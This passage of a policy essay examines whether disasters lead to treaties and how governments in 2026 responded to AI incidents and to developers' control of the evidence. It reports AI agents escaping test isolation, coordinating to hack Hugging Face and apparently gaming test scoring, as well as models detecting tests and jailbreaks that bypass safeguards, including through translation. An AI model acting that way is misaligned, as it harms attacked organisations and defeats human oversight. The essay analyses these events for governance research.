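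The obligation was also modest. A government has to report an accident only if contamination is likely to cross a border and affect safety in another country, and it can ask others to keep the details confidential. The convention leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers of the time promised to report serious ones voluntarily. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but delegates referred this and other proposals to the IAEA's board. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to consider paying. Governments agreed on this convention five months after Chernobyl, but took eight years to agree on one meant to make accidents less likely. That was the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how countries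 run their reactors and came in 1994, according to the IAEA.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, but even the duty to warn has been hard to enforce. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia may not have had to report an accident even if there was one.

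The delegates of 1986 didn't need to know what had caused the explosion. International experts first blamed mainly the reactor's operators, then in 1992 put much more weight on flaws in its design. The two conventions were just as useful under either explanation, because neighbouring countries need a warning whatever the cause. A treaty on reactor design signed in 1986 might have dealt with the wrong problem.

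The number of deaths does not explain why Chernobyl led to treaties. The official toll was 31 when delegates adopted them. Less than two years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on preventing major industrial accidents until 1993, and about 20 countries have ratified it. Chernobyl's fallout landed on farms in other countries, whereas the gas at Bhopal stayed in India. This fits Dimitrov's finding about forests, that governments respond mainly to harm that crosses borders.

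### The pandemic and its unfinished treaty

A deadlier outbreak does not necessarily lead to a faster treaty, as SARS and COVID-19 show. SARS killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Governments had been revising the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting outbreaks, since 1995, and they adopted the revision in 2005. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. The United States had left the talks by then.

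Governments adopted the agreement before it was complete. Companies need samples and genetic data from a new virus to make vaccines, so rich countries want everyone to share these quickly. Developing countries want a guaranteed supply of vaccines in return, because in 2021 many of them waited while richer countries bought the first doses. Under the main text, participating manufacturers should set aside a fifth of their production for the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Governments left the terms of this exchange to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. The agreement can't open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

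As in the later cholera talks, the delegates who argued over the annex disagreed about who should give what to whom, not about how viruses spread. The pandemic probably made the dispute harder to settle. Before 2020, a government could only guess where it would stand in the queue for vaccines, but by 2022 every government knew. A catastrophe, like good research, can reveal who wins and who loses, and so remove the veil of uncertainty that might have made a fair rule easier to accept.

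Wilkinson and colleagues are probably too harsh when they write that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture. Governments amended the Health Regulations in 2024, adding a new level of alert for pandemics, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later. Still, they could change an old treaty sooner than write a new one, which supports the paper's main finding about existing institutions.

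### A ban on weather warfare

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft flew about 2,600 secret missions to seed clouds over Laos and Vietnam. The aim was to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud, but the Pentagon could never say how much rain the seeding had caused. Journalists exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, and the US Senate called for a treaty in 1973. In 1974, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to discuss one. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

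The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate nature. Its drafters were mostly concerned with artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and redirected hurricanes, which no army could produce. American cloud seeding during the Vietnam War gave them a precedent, but hardly anyone regarded it as a catastrophe. The convention is therefore a fairly clear case of governments making a treaty without a shared disaster.

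The treaty is also weak. It bans only uses whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Critics complained that this seemed to permit smaller operations. Governments could argue either way about whether the ban would cover the seeding over Laos, which affected a large area for months at a time but may have done little damage. The convention allows research and peaceful uses. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the United States and Russia each have a veto. No army is known to have used cloud seeding in war since, perhaps because the technique doesn't work very well.

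Governments also agreed to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the protocol on blinding lasers without a shared catastrophe. All three agreements required little of governments, but so did the Chernobyl conventions. Basel III is therefore the strongest evidence for the crisis argument, because banks and governments accepted an expensive rule that they would probably have resisted before 2008.

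### Proof, attention and a deadline

A catastrophe can give governments public attention, a deadline, and proof that a danger is real. Without a catastrophe, experts can supply the proof more easily than the attention or the deadline.

Scientists had measured fallout crossing borders since the 1950s, so proving that it does so did not require Chernobyl. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs because of a theory and models of ozone loss, before anyone had explained the Antarctic hole. Careful research can even be better proof than a disaster, because a disaster often leaves its cause in dispute, as the first account of Chernobyl and the argument over the origin of COVID-19 show. But experts can supply such proof only if they can study the danger safely and other people trust their results.

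Scientific panels are much less good at attracting attention. The IPCC has published reports since 1990, but none has caused nearly as much alarm as the Chernobyl disaster did in one week in 1986. Journalists and campaigners can do more, as they did with cloud seeding and landmines, but they usually need victims or a scandal to point to. Too much alarm can also produce bad rules. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's prediction that after an AI disaster on that scale, people would say "shut it down". He wants developers to be required to prove that their systems are safe before such a disaster happens.

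A catastrophe creates a deadline, which experts can't do. Leaders know the public will soon lose interest, so those who want a treaty have to hurry. Governments can set their own deadlines, as Canada did when it gave the landmine talks 14 months, but they can also ignore them, as they did with the Pandemic Agreement. A self-imposed deadline seems to work mainly for governments that already want a deal.

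Yvette Cooper (2026), then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, a July 2026 Chatham House essay, that governments agreed on nuclear rules only after they had seen Hiroshima. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she continued (quoted in Bicer, 2026, *UK's top diplomat warns of 'AI Hiroshima' and shifting world order*).

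The order of events is right, but we can infer little from it about whether a disaster was necessary. The bomb was an official secret until August 1945, so governments could not have negotiated openly about it before then. Agreement also took a long time after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes how the shock briefly made radical ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Those proposals, including the Baruch Plan, failed, and governments didn't finish the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. According to one study in the review, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

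Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons and drew governments' attention to it as much as any event could, yet they still took more than two decades to reach that treaty. Even a comparable AI catastrophe might therefore not produce an agreement, so Cooper's warning may be too optimistic.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Governments had some warning of the dangers of AI before July 2026. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had jointly said that AI-driven attacks that could overwhelm defences were only months away.

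Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in September.

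These incidents got attention. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, compared with close to 50 the year before. He also said the incidents had prompted the UN and Barbados to hold a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill helped to organise the summit, so he had a reason to stress the connection, and more countries might have mentioned AI anyway because of the companies' new models. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models.

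The Bridgetown summit ended on 23 November with an appeal from its hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework within a year. He wants independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that Guterres presented the summit as a chance to build a "shared understanding" of new risks and learn from serious incidents.

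Government experts had finished two draft conventions four months after Chernobyl, but four months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had only an appeal and no draft treaty. This is probably both because the AI incidents did far less damage, with none known to have injured anybody, and because the UN had no equivalent of the IAEA's guidelines to turn into a treaty. Governments can address the lack of guidelines before a worse incident happens. A duty to report serious AI incidents that could affect other countries would be a small burden, and governments could accept it while they still disagreed about why the agents had behaved as they did.

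Governments have not drawn the same lessons from the incidents. In February, before the incidents, the American official Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). In September, the United States agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents. But its main response at home was a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported. The accord treats the incidents largely as a problem of how American companies manage their systems.

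It is harder to tell how the Chinese government interpreted the incidents. Its agreement to the channel suggests that it saw some common danger. But American companies had built all the agents involved, so it could also see the incidents as the United States' failure to control its own industry. Neither view would necessarily lead it to accept limits on Chinese developers.

Smaller countries asked who would pay. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that buyers should be able to switch off what they have bought. Gill told Goldberg that any AI system, not just the most advanced models, can do harm when people use it without adequate safeguards. A treaty based on his view would cover far more than one meant to prevent another attack like July's.

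The incidents are therefore not yet a shared catastrophe, meaning a disaster that all the negotiating parties recognise as an instance of the same danger. They could become one if investigators in several countries reached similar conclusions, but those investigators would need access to the evidence. Swedish technicians detected Chernobyl's fallout with their own instruments before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its own systems, but OpenAI held most of the records of what the agents had written to one another.

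## Whose understanding counts when companies hold the evidence?

Governments could collect much of the evidence themselves for most of the dangers they have negotiated about. They set off the nuclear explosions that seismologists learned to detect, and they paid for the research flights into the ozone hole. But frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold most of the evidence about AI. A government that wants to know how an unreleased model behaves usually has to ask the company that built it.

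| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology | Governments | Chemical companies | Mostly private companies, in the United States and China |
| Who holds the evidence | Governments and the scientists who work for them | Universities and public agencies, though producers knew more about output and substitutes | Mainly the developers |
| Who has to hold back | Two governments for missile defences, a handful for nuclear tests | A few large producers and their many customers | Perhaps a dozen developers, and more if training gets cheaper |
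| Who profits from delay | Whichever side is ahead, and weapons makers | Producers without a substitute to sell | Developers with sales to protect or a rival to catch |
| How independent the experts are | Many advised their own governments | Mostly independent of the producers | Many of the best informed work for developers or need their permission |

Hatz reports that critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point to the role of private companies. Ozone depletion is a closer comparison in that respect, but anyone with the right instrument could measure the ozone layer, regardless of what the chemical producers thought of the results.

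### How DuPont changed its mind

DuPont had sold CFCs under the name Freon since the 1930s and made about a quarter of the world's supply. When Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, producers answered that nobody had detected any loss. In 1975 DuPont promised in full-page newspaper advertisements to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Through their trade association, producers also paid for university research on the atmosphere, and some of it helped the scientists who later confirmed the theory.

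DuPont began looking for CFC substitutes in the mid-1970s, spent about $15 million and largely stopped around 1980. Its chemists had found promising compounds, but these would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. The Reagan administration seemed unlikely to ban CFCs, and estimates of future ozone loss were falling. In 1980 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that the science was too uncertain for new rules and that American limits would only help foreign competitors.

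In September 1986 the alliance accepted a worldwide limit on the growth of CFC production, and a few days later DuPont called for international limits on emissions. The company also resumed its search for substitutes and said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. By then CFC production was growing again, and the models predicted serious ozone losses if the growth continued. A lawsuit by an environmental group had also forced the EPA to set a date for deciding on new rules. American producers therefore faced a real chance of limits that would not apply to their European competitors.

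The companies were still not ready to give up CFCs. Early in 1988, three senators reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the promise in the company's advertisements. He replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the international panel blamed man-made chlorine for the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's own atmospheric chemist, Mack McFarland, explained the findings to its managers. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

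James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argue that commercial advantage explains much of DuPont's support for regulation. CFCs were an old product with low profits, and brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. In an invented example, a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at a profit of $50 a tonne and earns $5,000. If a ban pushes its customers towards a patented substitute, it might sell only 60 tonnes but make $500 on each, or $30,000. DuPont probably did not already have such a substitute waiting, although some European officials suspected it did. It was not selling the main CFC replacement used in refrigerators in quantity until the early 1990s.

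Profit alone does not explain the timing, because DuPont's commercial prospects hardly changed between 4 and 24 March 1988, whereas the scientific evidence did. If the company had mainly wanted a ban to clear the market, it could have asked for one in 1987, when delegates were still arguing about how deep the cuts should be. But DuPont would probably have resisted the same evidence much more if CFCs had earned half its revenue, or if the Montreal Protocol had not already committed its competitors to cuts. The science seems to have determined when DuPont changed its position, and commercial conditions made the change affordable. Haas's view that experts influenced the company still holds, but it does not follow that they could have influenced any company at any time.

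A frontier AI developer would find a similar decision much harder, because advanced models are its main business. The report that changed DuPont's position also came from scientists whose data the company did not control.

### What only the developers can see

Developers can study unreleased models, their training data and methods, and records of what the models did inside the company. They also know about failures that the public never heard about. Even some basic facts are unclear to outsiders. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on what they disclose, found OpenAI's methods of acquiring training data "unclearly stated".

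Some governments have arranged to test models through voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. But these agreements can leave out the most important test, which is of the final safeguards. In April 2026 the British institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The British government therefore knew that an earlier set of safeguards had failed and had only the company's word that the new ones worked. The following month Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests whether models deceive their developers, warned that without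 deeper access governments might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

Outsiders can miss changes that show up in a company's internal data. Anthropic let METR examine such data and interview its researchers, and METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models.

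Other experts cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that mattered most to it, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot". He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a serious argument. It has no real equivalent in the ozone case, because publishing a measurement of chlorine did not help anybody make more of it. But the redactions also mean that governments must take the conclusion largely on trust.

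Laws have begun to give governments some of this evidence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The companies write those summaries themselves. The state can also sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not have chosen to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

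### The promise of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him and offered evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord later that month. The two pledges have since had quite different results.

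Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that evaluators had said in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with. On 15 October Anthropic added METR, a nonprofit. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

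METR was the only evaluator with this much freedom when Anthropic announced the arrangement. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which evaluators at the lowest level see less and need permission to publish. Anthropic compared its approach to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks, but those inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

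OpenAI first set out what it wanted from assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that its seven principles included time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, and their own accounts make clear that the access falls well short of what Altman had promised:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's control. OpenAI approves which employees they may speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
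- Transluce, a nonprofit, was due to start a six-week review of OpenAI's tests in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, which is a narrower task than it had proposed.
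- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, soon objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and said that outsiders find their blind spots through conversations with employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

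The pilots are still worth having. OpenAI gave outsiders access to unreleased models and to the models' written reasoning, which few people outside the company had seen. Apollo and Transluce may both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what was missing.

Outsiders with access to a company's evidence may still not understand it, because there can be too much for anyone to read. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack on site for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. OpenAI's employees could keep studying the same records for months.

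Even a perfect system of embedded evaluators would not give governments a shared understanding. The evaluators mostly work for American organisations, at American companies, under private contracts. This gives a Chinese or Brazilian official no new right to see the evidence, and no particular reason to trust people chosen by the company under examination. European governments funded their acid rain monitoring jointly, so each of them had a stake in the results. No AI developer has yet agreed to anything similar.

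### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. They can watch a model change during training, repeat a failure the same afternoon, and ask the colleague who wrote the code. They may also own shares in the company, and they can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three of its researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the company was right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors.

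An employee's interest can distort the evidence in either direction. A developer may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it because powerful products attract investors and strict rules would hurt smaller competitors. When McCandlish agreed with much of what METR found, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reader can't tell from his statement alone whether it was an honest warning or an advertisement.

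Governments can judge a company's claim partly by whether making it harms the company. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations was embarrassing and invited lawsuits, so governments have good reason to believe it. A developer gives up nothing by saying that its safeguards work, so that assurance needs independent confirmation. Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 was also an assurance of this kind, and it was out of date within three weeks.

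Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, complains that governments rely on information from the companies they are trying to govern. She runs a foundation and wants philanthropy to pay for independent testing, which would suit foundations like hers. Her complaint is fair, but excluding company experts would leave governments ignorant of the most important evidence. A more workable approach is for governments to hear them alongside people who have different interests and enough access to the evidence to contradict them.

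### Who goes to the unofficial talks

Track II dialogues could bring such people together across borders, but Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent American–Chinese talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They thought this kept attention on rivalry and national security rather than on how AI systems fail. Pugwash had the opposite mix, with physicists who could explain missile defence to one another but had to learn diplomacy.

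Some organisers have tried to copy that model. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend inviting mainly people with a technical background, keeping each person's remarks confidential, and including third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest. They expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say. But those ties could also give them someone to report to, as with the Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

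Technical experts are also the people most likely to reveal something they shouldn't. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. Participants might explain how to build a more powerful system, because some methods for making a model safer also make it more useful. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control and easier to sell. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country or company is, perhaps just by mentioning which research it funds. A developer that fears either outcome can decline to send its staff, depriving the talks of the people who know most.

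It is uncertain how much harm such a disclosure would do. Guest and Williams note that in a race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, unlike the earlier one by Armstrong and colleagues, disclosure increases the danger only where a small lead makes winning much more likely. Both models treat each company as a single person making careful calculations. Guest and Williams therefore consider national security a stronger reason for caution than racing, and suggest low-risk subjects, such as how companies have carried out safety assessments or which limits nobody should cross.

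These subjects are useful, but they leave out most of the evidence that developers now keep to themselves. Nuclear safety raised the same problem. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding (2024) found that when America cooperated with Russia and China, more complex safety technology required more trust between the two sides, because each had to expose sensitive information to share it. Governments can discuss general principles now, but to compare what their most advanced models have done, they will probably have to agree first on who may see the records and what those people may repeat.

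### Similar dangers, different priorities

American and Chinese official documents have started to name some of the same dangers. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to test how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A Chinese safety framework published two months later also warned about knowledge of such weapons. Its successor, Framework 3.0, covers models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments, according to an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express. California's law also covers models that evade their developer's control.

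The two countries still supervise developers differently. Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, but its guidance is unenforceable. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Officials can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, and may require an assessment before a launch. In the United States, the accord relies on companies' internal controls and non-government auditors. A Chinese official can therefore demand what METR has to negotiate for, but no independent evaluator has a continuing place inside a Chinese developer. Both systems have a gap where a company trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally. In China, publishing a model for download may not count as offering a service either.

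Governments can agree on the dangers and still distrust each other's remedies. Amodei's essay paired slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking sales of advanced chips to China. Asked about the essay, China's foreign ministry objected to "threat narratives" and did not comment on the idea of slowing down. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. The Soviet government judged the Baruch Plan in much the same way. A study in Hatz's review concludes that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

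Countries without frontier developers often have different concerns. The African Union's strategy on AI, adopted in 2024, concentrates on skills, data, computing power and economic development. The same year, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer countries build their own capacity. For these governments, being cut off from a useful technology is one of the dangers. They might see a treaty that limited who may train or buy advanced models as a way of keeping them out, much as China and India saw the limits on CFCs until richer countries offered to pay.

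They also have evidence that developers lack. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 answered many that it would have refused in English, although OpenAI had tested the model for months before releasing it. The company has since changed its models many times, but a developer in San Francisco is still unlikely to notice by itself how a chatbot misleads patients in Zulu or helps someone defraud a bank in Bridgetown. Local doctors, banks and regulators see those harms first. If governments define the danger only by what developers can measure inside their own systems, they will leave out much of what most countries want a treaty to address.

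## What have efforts to build a shared understanding of AI risk produced?

For three years, scientists, think tanks and governments have tried to build a common view of AI risk across borders. They have produced two international assessments, several joint statements by Western and Chinese experts, and an agreement between the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. By early December 2026, none of this had led to a binding international limit on what frontier developers may train or release. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, but it adopted them in 2024 through its own legislature.

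### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two assessments, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, chairs the report. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Around 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided on the final text. They review existing research and describe where experts disagree, but do not recommend policies. Governments can easily support the report because nominating an adviser does not commit them to any finding.

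The February edition reported that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also warned that some models could detect tests, which makes test results less reliable. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People can reasonably dispute whether that counts as a loss of control, but a government relying on the February edition would not have expected it so soon.

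Bengio's team timed the report for a summit in New Delhi later that month. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to Time magazine. It still joined China and dozens of other governments at the summit in signing a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI, in which every measure was voluntary. A government could evidently sign such a declaration without endorsing the report meant to inform it.

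### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. Governments limited it to non-military uses of AI and asked it to review existing research every year without recommending policies. The 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was overstepping its mandate and should not dictate how countries govern AI. The panel had not yet met, so the objection was to the UN's role rather than to any scientific finding. Two Americans joined the panel despite their government's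 opposition.

Governments had already disagreed about how closely they should supervise the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments could influence it. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for the panel's work, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its own rules.

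Oweke thinks a scientific panel needs both credibility and political legitimacy, and that increasing one can reduce the other. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, so a minister cannot easily dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegate accepted. But those delegates can also weaken the wording or delay publication, as they are now doing with the timing of the next climate reports. Governments cannot block the UN panel's reports in this way, but they have not accepted the findings either.

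The panel works faster than the IPCC. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, whereas Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years. It can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, though other scientists check these less thoroughly than the reports. The first brief, on the Hugging Face attack, came out on 21 September, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

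Independence from companies has been harder to secure than independence from governments. Nearly all the negotiators wanted it, Oweke reports, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. One of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, told reporters in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio and does not work for an AI company, made much the same complaint at the same event, which weakens any suspicion that Barral was defending her employer. Bengio, who is more worried than most of his colleagues, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

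The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Taken literally, this means that governments must understand AI before they can govern it. But the panel, whose scientists Guterres had put forward, also warned that policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may lose their chance to act, so governments might have to act before they understand the risk.

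### Scientists who agreed on red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in Britain in October 2023. The participants draft a statement together, and those who agree sign it. The organisers mostly invite people who already take severe risks seriously, so a signed statement shows that concerned scientists in China and the West share a view, but it is weaker evidence of what other scientists think.

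At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that no system should carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm, or be able to keep its designers from recognising that it could cross the other four lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines for which each country could verify the others' compliance.

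Two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 governments and the European Union promised in Seoul to work out the thresholds at which AI risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it ended without any. China did not sign the Seoul statement, but its later safety framework covers several of the same dangers as the red lines. Chinese scientists may have passed these ideas on to officials, but officials could also have found them in the research literature.

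The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the statement's wording. AI agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had told them to make, but they crossed the red line only if the harm was "serious", a term the scientists had not defined. If the statement had been a treaty, OpenAI could have argued that none of it applied. The scientists shared an understanding of what they feared but left others to draft a rule.

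### Did experts prepare the nuclear statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known result that supporters of unofficial AI talks can point to. Experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had already reached the same view.

American and Chinese specialists in national security and technology began a dialogue around 2019. They met regularly in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which participants wrote in early 2024. They agreed that people should keep control of nuclear decisions and that weapons using AI should remain under appropriate human oversight. They also began a glossary, starting with six terms such as "autonomy" and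 "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write common ones, which let each side learn what the other meant without conceding anything.

The participants wrote that they had worked discreetly partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in discussing these subjects directly. The experts recorded their agreement months before the presidents announced theirs, which is consistent with that aim.

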